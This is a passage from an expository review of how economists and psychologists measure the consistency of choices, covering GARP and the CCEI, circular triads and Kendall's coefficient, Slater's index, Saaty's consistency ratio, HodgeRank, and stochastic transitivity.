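Consistency improved between the ages of 7 and 11 but hardly at all after that. The second graders had twice as many violations as the undergraduates, yet their mean CCEI was almost the same, so most of their violations must have been small. Among the 37 sixth graders with scores on a state mathematics test, those who scored higher were not significantly more consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues acknowledge that a harder test might reveal differences between the older groups.

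People can be just as consistent when deciding how much to give away. Andreoni and Miller gave 142 students eight budgets to divide between themselves and someone else, with exchange rates that made giving cheap or expensive. Only 9 percent violated GARP, far fewer than if they had chosen at random, though a student who always kept everything would also have satisfied it.

Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017), in *Testing consumer theory*, tested consistency outside the laboratory by randomly varying the terms offered in fundraising letters from the Bavarian State Opera. In one version, an anonymous donor would match every gift in full, while in another he would match only gifts above €50. Anyone who wants to give more than €50 faces the same options under both offers, so the two groups should make similar gifts above that amount. The average gifts were €92 and €98. In 13 of 14 comparisons of this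 kind, the researchers found no reason to reject consistent preferences, and they conclude that the behavior of at least 80 percent of donors fits GARP.

But each person received one letter and made one choice, so the test can't show whether any individual chose inconsistently. It relies on random assignment to make the groups alike, and only 780 of the 18,725 recipients gave anything. The results are much weaker evidence about individuals than those of the laboratory experiments.

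### The portfolio task

In 2007 Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv introduced a way to collect many more choices from each person. A student sees a budget line on a screen and clicks on a point. The point's coordinates are the numbers of tokens in her two accounts, and a random draw decides which account pays out. The slope of the line sets the relative price of the two kinds of token. The computer draws the lines at random, so they cross often. A student can make 50 choices in a session. The average CCEI in this experiment was 0.937, according to Chen and colleagues.

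In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) later gave the task to members of the CentERpanel, an internet panel of about 2,000 households that Silverman (2015) describes as representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant faced 25 budget lines. The sample was 1,182 households, according to a blog post about the study, *Who is rational?* (2011). The average CCEI was 0.881, lower than the students' average even though the students had twice as many opportunities to contradict themselves. Men, younger people and people with more income or education tended to score higher.

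The task is harder with three accounts. Ahn and co-authors ran a three-account experiment in 2014, and Aguiar and Kashaev used its data to test a forecasting model. The 154 participants had a mean CCEI of 0.870, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP over 50 budgets. In the three-account experiment by Dembo and colleagues, half of the 168 students had a CCEI of at least 0.968, so a typical student made some mistakes but none that wasted much money.

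### Expected utility and its rivals

Dembo and colleagues wanted to know which part of expected utility theory people violate. For decades, researchers have mainly suspected the independence axiom. It requires someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B to still prefer A when both gambles are diluted in the same way, for example by adding an equal chance of winning nothing.

In 1953 Maurice Allais constructed choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. They prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million replaced by an 89 percent chance of nothing in both options, so no expected utility function fits both choices.

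Theorists responded with models that drop independence but still assume that people have a complete and transitive ranking and respect dominance. In rank-dependent utility, for example, the weight a person gives to an outcome depends on its probability and on whether it is the best or the worst she could get.

To compare these theories, Dembo and colleagues calculated three versions of the CCEI for each student. The first requires only GARP, the second also requires respect for dominance, and the third requires expected utility. Each version is stricter than the last, so a student's score can only stay the same or fall from one to the next. A score for a rival theory such as rank-dependent utility must lie between the second and third scores.

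Rival theories that drop independence can explain little of the students' departure from expected utility. The mean score was 0.875 with dominance and 0.852 with expected utility, so dropping independence could raise the average by at most 0.023. The remaining shortfall of 0.125 from a perfect score of 1 comes from violations of transitivity, completeness or dominance, which the rival theories also assume. For 85 percent of the students, this shortfall was larger than the part that dropping independence might explain. Dembo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from 956 people who had done the task with two accounts.

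The students' choices were closer to expected utility than respect for dominance alone would explain. Dembo and colleagues compared the students with simulated ones who respected dominance as much as they did but otherwise chose at random. The simulated students had lower expected utility scores.

Theories with cyclic preferences did even worse. In regret theory, for instance, a person compares each outcome with what she would have received from the alternative, which can lead her to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such theories can't explain direct contradictions between two budgets, and every student who violated GARP made at least one such contradiction. This is weak evidence about how people choose among options designed to provoke cycles, such as the gambles Amos Tversky used in 1969.

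Echenique, Imai and Saito emphasize that many people in experiments like these are consistent with utility maximization but not with expected utility. This is compatible with Dembo and colleagues' results. Among their students, 63 percent scored above 0.95 for GARP, but only 16 percent did for expected utility. Most of that drop comes from dominance, because adding that requirement to the GARP test already lowers the share to 28 percent.

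The experiment is less informative about the choices in Allais's example, which depend on how people treat a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. Its three accounts were equally likely to pay, so every outcome had a probability of one third, two thirds or one. Dembo and colleagues have shown that dropping the independence axiom does little to help explain how people divide ordinary budgets, but people may still violate the axiom often when probabilities are extreme.

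### What households buy

The best-known scanner data come from Echenique, Lee and Shum's 2011 study of American grocery shoppers, which grouped each household's purchases into 14 categories and about 26 periods. According to Kader, 396 of the 494 households violated GARP, though most of the violations were small. But the permutation test showed that high scores in these data are weak evidence of consistency.

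Crawford and Pless found a mean CCEI of 0.51 in the 2015 purchases of 1,664 Danish households, far below the averages of 0.97 and 0.99 that they cite for two earlier studies of monthly purchases. They kept every barcode separate and treated each day's shopping as one choice, which gave an average of 129 choices and almost 490 products per household. When a product's price was missing, they drew one at random from the prices at which people had bought it. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the resulting scores.

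Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to the larger number of choices, and argue that monthly totals hide real inefficiency. Their conclusion that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets doesn't follow, because the CCEI reflects only the worst purchase, and a household may have wasted very little on its other shopping trips.

Daily data can also make a sensible household look wasteful. Suppose paper towels cost $5 and soap $4 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Tuesday. A family runs out of towels on Monday and soap on Tuesday, and replaces each the same day. Both times it passes over the cheaper product, so it violates GARP and has a CCEI of 0.8. Crawford and Pless reply to such objections that a household may aim for a different level of utility each day. But here the family's needs have changed, and no single ranking of towels and soap fits both purchases.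 Adding up purchases over a month would, in this case, rightly remove the contradiction.

Crawford and Pless's main finding is that households whose main shopper reported more stress and anxiety, or more concern about money, had higher scores. They suggest that worriers pay more attention to prices. But the association is weak. Age, sex, income and other background characteristics explained 9.2 percent of the variation in scores, and adding seven measures of personality and mood raised this to only 10.2 percent.

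Worried people might also shop on fewer days, which would give them fewer chances to violate GARP. Crawford and Pless left the number of shopping days out of their main analysis because it may depend on a household's circumstances, but they report that including it makes little difference. The study is observational, so it can't establish that worry makes people's choices more consistent.

### Does the score measure ability?

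Someone who earns little or saves nothing may be making bad decisions, or she may have unusual tastes, few opportunities or poor information. Choi and colleagues proposed measuring decision-making quality by consistency, because an experimenter can control what people know and can afford. If someone's choices contradict one another in such an experiment, she is not following any stable preference.

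Choi and colleagues' strongest evidence that consistency matters outside the laboratory is its link to wealth. In the Dutch panel, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, after adjusting for current income, education and family structure. They report that this changed little when they also adjusted for past income, risk tolerance and personality. The task's payments were too small to explain the difference, so the score may reflect a skill that also helps people manage money. But wealth could instead improve consistency, if people with savings get more practice at financial decisions.

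A randomized trial avoids that problem for education. Kim and co-authors (2018) studied a program in Malawi that gave girls in secondary school a year of financial support. Four years later, those offered the support made more consistent choices in experiments about risk and about money now or later. This is good evidence that schooling can raise consistency scores, but it doesn't show whether schooling improved their decisions in general or only made them better at unfamiliar tasks with numbers.

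If the score measures a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen and colleagues tested this with regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of meat and vegetable purchases for 1,055 people, who also made 22 choices in a version of the portfolio task. The average CCEI was about 0.94 in both settings, well above the scores of random choosers. But a person's score in one setting did not help predict their score in the other. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, dividing money between risky accounts, money between themselves and a stranger, and a food budget between ham and tomatoes.

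| Scores compared | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk task and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Risk task and sharing task | 302 | 0.41 |
| Risk task and food task | 302 | 0.31 |
| Sharing task and food task | 302 | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different food categories | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Supermarket, different pairs of years | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The result was almost the same with the Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices. Chen and colleagues also calculated a correlation of 0.51 between the risk and time scores in Kim and co-authors' data, so scores from different experiments tend to agree.

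Noisy measurement must account for some of the gap between experiment and supermarket. The last row of the table shows that a person's supermarket score in one pair of years barely predicts her score in another. If the reliability of the supermarket score is about 0.15 and that of the experimental score about 0.5, two perfectly correlated abilities would produce an observed correlation of only √(0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27. But with 1,055 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.05, and dividing the upper end by 0.27 gives a true correlation of less than 0.2. This calculation is rough, but noise alone probably can't explain the gap.

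The supermarket score also reflects things other than ability. Chen and colleagues found that shoppers' preferences in spring differed from those in fall and winter, with a shift from meat toward vegetables. Someone who buys more vegetables when they are freshest may violate GARP without making a mistake. Shopping experience matters too, since people who shopped ten more days a month scored about 0.02 higher. In the risk task, the average score rose with practice from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

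The studies also disagree about who is more consistent. Chen and colleagues found no significant relation between income or education and the CCEI in their risk task, whereas the study of the Dutch panel did. In Denmark, richer households had slightly lower scores until Crawford and Pless accounted for worry and personality. A consistency score from an experiment seems to measure a real skill that is mostly specific to similar tasks. The evidence does not support using it as a general measure of how well someone makes decisions, and supports using a score from shopping data even less.

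### Rules of thumb that pass

People can also get a perfect score without weighing the options. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their snack experiment on economics professors and graduate students, hoping to compare the children with them. Most of the economists spent everything on one good. They later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP and cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they wanted.

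Someone who buys only juice every time passes the consistency test because her choices fit a utility function that depends almost entirely on juice. Several other choice rules also match a utility function exactly.

- Put the same number of tokens in every account. This fits someone who cares only about the worst outcome.
- Put everything in the cheapest account. This fits someone who cares only about the average payoff.
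- Spend the same amount on every account. This fits someone who maximizes the product of the payoffs.

For each of these rules, Dembo and colleagues show a student who roughly followed it. The third student's choices fit expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, but she may only have been splitting her budget into three equal parts.

With two goods, a person doesn't even need an exact rule. She satisfies GARP as long as she never buys a higher ratio of apples to loaves when apples are relatively more expensive. To see why, suppose two of her purchases contradict each other. Neither basket can contain at least as much of both goods as the other, so the first has more apples and the second more loaves. She could have afforded the second basket when she bought the first, so at those prices the extra apples cost at least as much as the extra loaves. She could also have afforded the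 first when she bought the second, so at those prices the extra apples cost no more than the extra loaves. At least one of these comparisons is strict, so apples were relatively more expensive when she bought the higher ratio of apples to loaves, which we assumed she never does. Since every violation of GARP with two goods includes a contradictory pair, she can't violate GARP.

A steady habit of leaning toward whatever is cheaper is therefore enough. Chen and colleagues found that people who followed this pattern closely in one task tended to do so in the others, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.54. Of the people who chose near the middle of the list in the risk task when the two prices were similar, 45 percent also did so in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Similar tastes might explain some of this, but Chen and colleagues think it more likely that people were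 using the same shortcuts on similar screens. They also cite a 2024 study by de Clippel, Oprea and Rozen, which found that people whose choices fit utility maximization often rely on simple rules that imitate it.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the score to measure ability, because a person who considers every budget carefully and makes a few mistakes will score lower than one who applies a rule without thinking. It would not trouble many economists, who claim only that people behave as if they were maximizing utility. A steady rule makes behavior predictable whatever the person is thinking, and it can also be a sensible way to save effort.

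The rule may even be a bad one. In the portfolio task, someone who always puts everything in the blue account has a CCEI of 1, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay. When blue tokens cost 2 and red tokens cost 1, she spends 10 on five blue tokens, but five red tokens would have given her the same chance of the same payoff for 5. If the test also requires choices to respect dominance, this choice alone limits her score to at most 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test had significantly higher scores for respecting dominance, but not significantly higher CCEIs.

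## Counting cycles in paired comparisons

Researchers usually measure inconsistency in paired comparisons by counting contradictions, because there are no prices from which to calculate how much money inconsistent choices waste. Suppose a judge compares every pair of n options once and has to pick a winner each time. The smallest contradiction is a circular triad, in which she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

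Longer cycles always contain a circular triad. Suppose a judge picked A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. She has also compared A with C. If she picked C, A, B and C form a circular triad, and if she picked A, the triad is A, C and D. The same step shortens a cycle of any length, so if a judge's choices contain no circular triads, they follow a ranking.

### The coefficient of consistence

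Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed in 1940 that the number of circular triads depends only on how many comparisons each option won. *Maximum number of strongly connected subtournaments*, a paper from 1965, gives a short proof. In a consistent triad, exactly one option beats the other two. In a circular triad, each option wins once. An option with w wins therefore comes top in one consistent triad for every pair of options it beat, which makes C(w, 2) = w(w − 1)/2 triads. Adding these up over all the options counts each consistent triad once, and the remaining triads must be circular:

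d = C(n, 3) − Σ C(wins, 2)

Here C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the total number of triads.

For example, a judge compares five paintings in pairs. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. Paintings A to E have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, respectively. Of the ten triads, 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 are consistent, so d = 2. The two circular triads are B, C, E and B, D, E.

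The number of circular triads is highest when the wins are as equal as possible, *Maximum number of strongly connected subtournaments* (1965) shows. With an odd number of options, they can all win equally often, and the maximum is (n³ − n)/24. With an even number they can't, and the maximum is (n³ − 4n)/24. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence compares d with this maximum:

- for odd n, ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n)
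- for even n, ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − 4n)

Five options can produce at most five circular triads, so the judge of the paintings has a coefficient of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

### Comparison with coin flips

A coefficient of 0.6 is only slightly better than someone would get on average by flipping a coin for every pair. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) point out in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* that three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular. Coin flips therefore make a quarter of all triads circular on average. With five options, that is 2.5 triads, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5. A coefficient of zero indicates more cycles than random choice would normally produce.

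*Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* (Harris and McShane, 2024) gives counts which imply that 480 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers about five options have two circular triads or fewer. A person answering by coin flip would therefore do at least as well as the judge of the paintings nearly half the time. About 12 percent of the possible sets (120 of the 1,024) have no circular triads, so even perfectly consistent answers about five options cannot rule out chance at the 5 percent level.

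More options make the test more powerful. The table's limits come from Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*. A judge who stays within the limit is more consistent than about 95 percent of judges who choose by coin flip.

| Options | Comparisons | Most circular triads possible | Average with coin flips | Limit at the 5% level | Coefficient at the limit |
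|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 8.75 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 36 | 30 | 21 | 13 | 0.57 |

One of Kendall and Babington Smith's examples is a dog that chose between six foods. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. That gives d = 20 − 15 = 5 and a coefficient of 0.375. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for statistical software, labels this result "moderate consistency", which is too generous because coin flips would also give d = 5 on average.

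A judge who passes the test probably did not choose at random, but a judge may fail for reasons other than carelessness. Kendall and Babington Smith suggested that some options may be too similar to tell apart, that the quality being judged may not vary along a single line, or that several effects may be at work at once. Iida notes that testers of taste and smell assume that the samples can be ranked and use the count to decide whether the taster is competent. Decision analysts often assume instead that the judge is competent and use the count to decide whether the options can be ranked, but the count cannot show which assumption is right.

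### How the coefficient depends on the options

The share of triads that are circular is easier to compare across lists of different lengths than the coefficient, which also depends on the number of options, n. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate the coefficient into this share and a factor that depends only on n. If a tenth of triads are circular, the coefficient is 0.9 with three options, 0.8 with five and 0.72 with nine, and it approaches 0.6 as the list grows.

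But the share of circular triads also depends on which options the researcher includes. Pokharel and colleagues analyze a model in which options are evenly spaced in quality and the judge makes fewer mistakes the farther apart two options are. Nearly all cycles then involve close neighbors. The expected number of cycles grows in proportion to n, while the number of triads grows with n³, so the coefficient approaches 1 in long lists even though the judge is no better at telling neighbors apart. A researcher can therefore raise someone's score by adding options that are obviously better or worse than the rest. However, when Pokharel and colleagues had language models decide who most needed housing or emergency care, the share stayed roughly constant as the list grew.

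Long lists also require many comparisons, with 435 pairs for 30 options. If the researcher picks pairs at random, the share of circular triads among the triads with all three comparisons is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full set. Comparing 40 percent of the pairs will complete about 6.4 percent (0.4³) of the 4,060 triads, which still leaves about 260 to check.

The coefficient breaks down if the judge may declare ties. Suppose that among four options she prefers A to B and C to D, and calls every other pair equal. Each of the four triads then contains two ties and one preference, which is inconsistent. For instance, she calls A equal to C and C equal to B, yet prefers A to B. The coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar would give answers of this kind. The formula's maximum for n = 4 is two inconsistent triads, so four would make the coefficient −1. *Inconsistency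 in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) derives a new maximum for comparisons with ties.

### The fewest reversals

In *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (1961), Patrick Slater proposed a different measure. For every possible ranking, the researcher counts the judge's answers that disagree with it. Slater's index, i, is the smallest of these counts, which is also the fewest answers that must be reversed to make the record consistent. Slater objected that Kendall and Babington Smith counted triads only because it was simple and convenient.

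The judge of the paintings has i = 1, because reversing her choice of E over B leaves the ranking A, B, C, D, E. The dog has i = 2. It chose apple over meat, although it chose meat over each of the other four foods and each of those four over apple. Reversing that choice removes four of its five circular triads. Removing the fifth, which consists of biscuit, pear and cheese, takes another reversal.

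Two people can be the same number of reversals away from a ranking and still have very different numbers of cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two people who compare 102 shapes, numbered 0 to 101, in pairs. Each prefers the higher-numbered shape in every pair but one, so reversing that one choice would produce a ranking. The first person prefers shape 0 to shape 2, which creates one cycle of three (2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2). The second prefers shape 0 to shape 101, which creates 100 such cycles, one for each shape in between.

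Both people still have a coefficient above 0.99, because 102 options can produce up to 44,200 circular triads. The position of the exception matters much more in short lists. Someone who follows a ranking of five options, except that she picks the last over the first, has three circular triads and a coefficient of 0.4. That is below the average for answers chosen by coin flip, although nine of her ten answers fit the ranking.

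The better measure depends on the likely source of the error. If the judge pressed the wrong key, this could have happened on any pair, so it makes sense to use Slater's index, which counts a single slip once however many cycles it creates. If people mostly err when options are hard to tell apart, choosing the worst option over the best is difficult to explain as an error, and the larger number of cycles it creates is informative.

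Slater's index is much harder to compute than d. Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings, and 20 have more than two quintillion. If we draw each answer as an arrow from winner to loser, the index is the size of the minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. This is the problem behind the minimum cost index for budget data, except that every arrow has the same weight. The problem is NP-hard, and Conitzer's *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* shows that it remains NP-hard when every pair has a clear winner.

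Conitzer also gives a way to divide some problems into smaller ones. If every option outside a group either beats all its members or loses to all of them, at least one best ranking keeps the group together. The dog's biscuit, pear and cheese form such a group, since meat and chocolate beat all three and apple loses to all three. The researcher can therefore rank the three foods separately, then treat them as a block. A rougher method is to reverse the answers involved in the most cycles. Mikhailov and Siraj use such a procedure and report results similar to those of exact optimization.

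Even when the index is known, there may be several best rankings. Reversing any one of the three answers in a single circular triad makes it consistent, and each reversal gives a different order. Maas and colleagues, who wanted to help choose treatments for cancer of the larynx, use repeated choices to select among the rankings. Their method never reverses a choice that the person made every time, and first reverses those she wavered over. If the choices she always made form a cycle, the method stops with a recommendation to reconsider the data, since the cycle may be real.

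### Ratio judgments

Circular triads depend only on which option wins each comparison, but some researchers also ask by how much it wins. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, people say how many times more important one option is than another, usually on a scale up to 9. If A is twice as important as B, and B is twice as important as C, then A should be four times as important as C.

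Saaty's measure uses a table of all these ratios. The table's largest eigenvalue, λ, equals n if all the ratios agree with each other, and is larger if not. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index for randomly filled tables. By Saaty's rule of thumb, a consistency ratio of up to 0.1 is acceptable.

With three options, λ = 1 + x^(1/3) + x^(−1/3), where x is the stated ratio of A to C divided by the ratio that the other two judgments imply. If the person says that A is eight times as important as C instead of four, then x = 2, λ is about 3.054 and the consistency index is 0.027. Saaty's average index for random tables of this size is 0.58, so the consistency ratio is about 0.05. She passes, although one of her answers is double what the others imply.

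*Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) notes that, with three options, almost all the indices proposed for ratio judgments are functions of one another, so they carry the same information. With more options, the indices differ in how they combine the triads.

A low consistency ratio does not guarantee a ranking. If someone says that A is 1.1 times as important as B, B is 1.1 times as important as C, and C is 1.1 times as important as A, the consistency ratio is below 0.01, yet the answers form a cycle. That may be reasonable, since the differences are tiny. An example with eight options that Iida discusses is harder to defend. One answer makes option 2 four times as important as option 3, while the rest of the table implies that it is about a quarter as important. This answer contradicts the order of the options in six triads, one of which is a full cycle while the others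 involve ties. But the consistency ratio is only about 0.05, because the error is averaged over a table of 28 comparisons.

Comparisons can also have inconsistent ratios without any cycles. Iida gives a cycle-free table for seven options in which the first option is twice as important as the second and the second twice as important as the third. These ratios imply that the first is four times as important as the third, but the table says three. Counting cycles is therefore enough for someone who needs only a ranking, but someone who wants to divide a budget according to the weights should also check the ratios.

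### Splitting margins into a ranking and a cycle

HodgeRank, which Jiang and co-authors introduced in 2011, applies to judgments of the margin by which one option beats another. It splits these margins into a part that fits a ranking and a part made up of cycles. The ranking part gives each option a score, and the difference between two scores is the predicted margin. The method chooses the scores that minimize the squared errors.

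Suppose a taster prefers tea to coffee by 4 points, coffee to juice by 3, and tea to juice by 1. If her preferences were consistent, she would prefer tea to juice by 7. Adding the margins around the loop from tea to coffee to juice and back to tea gives 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 points, but consistent margins would sum to zero. HodgeRank spreads this excess equally over the three comparisons, 2 points each.

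| Comparison | Stated margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Coffee over juice | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Juice over tea | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 26 | 14 | 12 |

When every pair has been compared, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by n, the number of options. Tea scores (4 + 1)/3 = 5/3, coffee −1/3 and juice −4/3, and the differences between these scores are the margins in the ranking part. The squared margins in the ranking and cyclic parts always add up to the total for the original margins, which here is 14 + 12 = 26. By this measure, 12/26, or 46 percent, of the taster's judgments is cyclic, even though she has no circular triad, because she prefers tea to both other drinks and coffee to juice. If she had preferred juice to tea by 2 points instead, her choices would form a cycle, and the cyclic share would be 27/29, or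 93 percent.

The same logic applies to Saaty's ratios, because taking logarithms turns ratios into margins and multiplication into addition. The cube root in the formula for λ comes from dividing the excess equally among three comparisons.

If some pairs were never compared, the margins can have a third part. Four options compared only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A) may form a cycle even though no three of them have all been compared with one another. HodgeRank separates cycles around such larger loops from cycles within triads.

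Pokharel and colleagues say that the coefficient of consistence summarizes the size of the cyclic part, and that this part is negligible when the coefficient is near 1. The first claim holds if each win counts as a margin of 1, because more circular triads then mean a larger cyclic part, but the second is false. If tea beats coffee, coffee beats juice and tea beats juice, all by 1, the coefficient is 1, but scores that fit the first two margins would put tea 2 points ahead of juice. One ninth of the total is cyclic here, and the share approaches one third as a perfectly consistent list gets longer. A researcher who has only wins and losses should use d, the number of circular triads.

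Observed margins also contain noise. *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* (2024) treats each observed margin as a true margin plus a random error, and allows cycles in the true margins. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the sum around a loop of three has a standard deviation of √3 × 2, or about 3.5 points. The taster's excess of 6 points is less than two standard deviations from zero, so her true margins may well sum to zero around the loop.

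### Cutoffs without a model of error

Researchers often turn counts like these into a single measure for a group or a person. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, propose an "intransitivity ratio" for judging the quality of rankings derived from people's choices between pictures and from macaques' and mice's choices between drinks. They expect the ratio to be higher when the options are similar in value. However, a group can show cycles even if everyone in it is consistent, because people with different rankings can together produce a majority cycle, as the adviser's different rankings on different days did in the example of the three meeting places.

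Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a count of zero is a sign of transitivity, but argue that it is unclear what one can infer from a positive count about how close people are to being transitive. They point out that a group with few cyclic patterns can violate a statistical model of transitive choice while a group with many more does not.

This criticism led to a dispute over a brain-imaging study that Kalenscher and co-authors published in 2010. Thirty participants chose between five lotteries, two at a time, with every pair repeated 20 times. The researchers devised their own index of intransitivity and classified the 18 people who scored above about 0.3 as intransitive. They then looked for differences in brain activity, so the results depended on this classification.

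Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary also titled *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the index was not based on any model of how people choose. They reanalyzed the data with two models of transitive preference, one in which a person's ranking varies between trials and one in which the ranking is fixed but the person makes errors. They compared these models, and two that allow intransitive preferences, with a fifth that placed no limits on the choice probabilities. They classified a participant only when the data strongly favored one account.

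| Brown and colleagues' classification | All 30 participants | The 18 whom the index classified as intransitive |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive, with a varying ranking | 6 | 3 |
| Transitive, with a fixed ranking and errors | 8 | 0 |
| A model that allows intransitivity | 7 | 6 |
| Not enough evidence | 9 | 9 |

The index did not even rank people correctly. One participant scored 0.30, barely enough to count as intransitive, but the evidence against both transitive models was very strong. Another scored higher, at 0.42, but the data strongly favored a transitive model. Brown and colleagues recommended abandoning the index and repeating the brain analysis with only the participants they could classify.

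Brown and colleagues' results support dropping the index, but they don't show that most of the 18 were transitive. Only three moved to a transitive model, and half remained unclassified. For eight of the 18, including two left unclassified, their figures are strong evidence against both transitive models. The index picked out a group in which intransitivity was more likely, but its cutoff could not identify which members were intransitive.

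## Telling noise from intransitive preference in repeated choices

Someone asked to choose between A and B 20 times may pick A 15 times and B five times. Researchers can't tell from such rates alone whether the person's preferences are transitive, because that depends on why the answers vary. The person may have one ranking and make occasional errors, have a ranking that changes from day to day, or have preferences that really form a cycle. Each explanation puts different limits on the rates, so researchers who disagree about the source of the variation have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

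### Four conditions on choice rates

Suppose a person picks A over B with probability p and B over C with probability q, where p and q are both at least one half. The table lists four conditions on r, the probability that she picks A over C. The third column gives the lowest r that each condition allows when p is 0.9 and q is 0.8.

| Condition | Lowest r allowed | Example | Theory that implies it |
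|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 1/2 | 0.5 | One ranking, with errors less than half the time on every pair |
| Triangle inequality | p + q − 1 | 0.7 | A ranking that can change between trials, with no errors |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | The smaller of p and q | 0.8 | One utility scale, with some pairs harder to compare than others |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | The larger of p and q | 0.9 | One utility scale, with all pairs equally easy to compare |

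If someone has a single ranking and errs less than half the time on each pair, she picks the option she ranks higher in most trials. Her majority choices then match her ranking and can't form a cycle, so they satisfy weak transitivity.

The triangle inequality comes from the mixture model, in which a person has a ranking on every trial but not always the same one. If she ranks A above B in a share p of the trials and B above C in a share q, she must do both in a share of at least p + q − 1. In those trials she also ranks A above C.

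Strong transitivity holds in any model where the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their utilities, rising with the first option's utility and falling with the second's. One example is the logit model, which economists often use to study travel and shopping choices. Suppose a person's utility for A is at least as high as for B, and her utility for B is at least as high as for C. She must then pick A over C at least as often as A over B, because C is no better than B, and at least as often as B over C, because A is no worse than B.

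Moderate transitivity allows some pairs to be harder to compare than others, even when the difference in utility is the same. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of laptops, which are easy to compare if they differ only in color and hard to compare if they have different operating systems, speeds and storage. The choice probability now depends on the utility difference divided by the difficulty of the comparison, and difficulty behaves like a distance. If A is one unit better than B, B is one unit better than C, and both comparisons have a difficulty of 1, then A is two units better than C and the difficulty of comparing them is at most 2. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least 1. Since the ratio is 1 for the other two pairs, r, the rate of choosing A over C, can't fall below their rates. Without the limit on difficulty, only weak transitivity is guaranteed.

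Because p + q − 1 is never larger than p or q, anyone whose choices satisfy strong or moderate transitivity also satisfies the triangle inequality. Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality are independent, meaning that neither implies the other.

### Two advisers

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with two academic advisers. The first always meets her student near the room where she has just taught. She chooses the alumni center over the library 2/3 of the time, the library over the coffee shop 2/3 of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 1/3 of the time. These rates violate weak transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum it allows.

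The second adviser, given the same choices, has rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. His majority choices follow a ranking, so he satisfies weak transitivity. But no mixture of rankings can explain his choices. If a mixture ranks the alumni center above the library 90 percent of the time, and the library above the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, it must rank the alumni center above the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time. He picks the alumni center over the coffee shop only 70 percent of the time.

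Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only the second adviser's rationality is in question, but his preferences may be transitive too. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe a person who always ranks x above y and y above z, but errs 5 percent of the time on each of those pairs and 25 percent of the time when comparing x with z. Her choice rates are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75, which violate the triangle inequality because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is greater than 1. The second adviser may likewise have a single ranking and err 10, 10 and 30 percent of the time on the three pairs. It would be odd to err most often on the two options farthest apart in value, but this could happen if they are also the hardest to compare.

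### The rates that a mixture can produce

With three options, we can plot how often a person chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. At each of the eight corners, she gives the same answers every time. Six corners represent the six possible rankings, and the other two represent cycles. If her ranking varies, her point is an average of the six ranking corners, weighted by how often she holds each ranking. All such averages together form a solid called the linear-ordering polytope.

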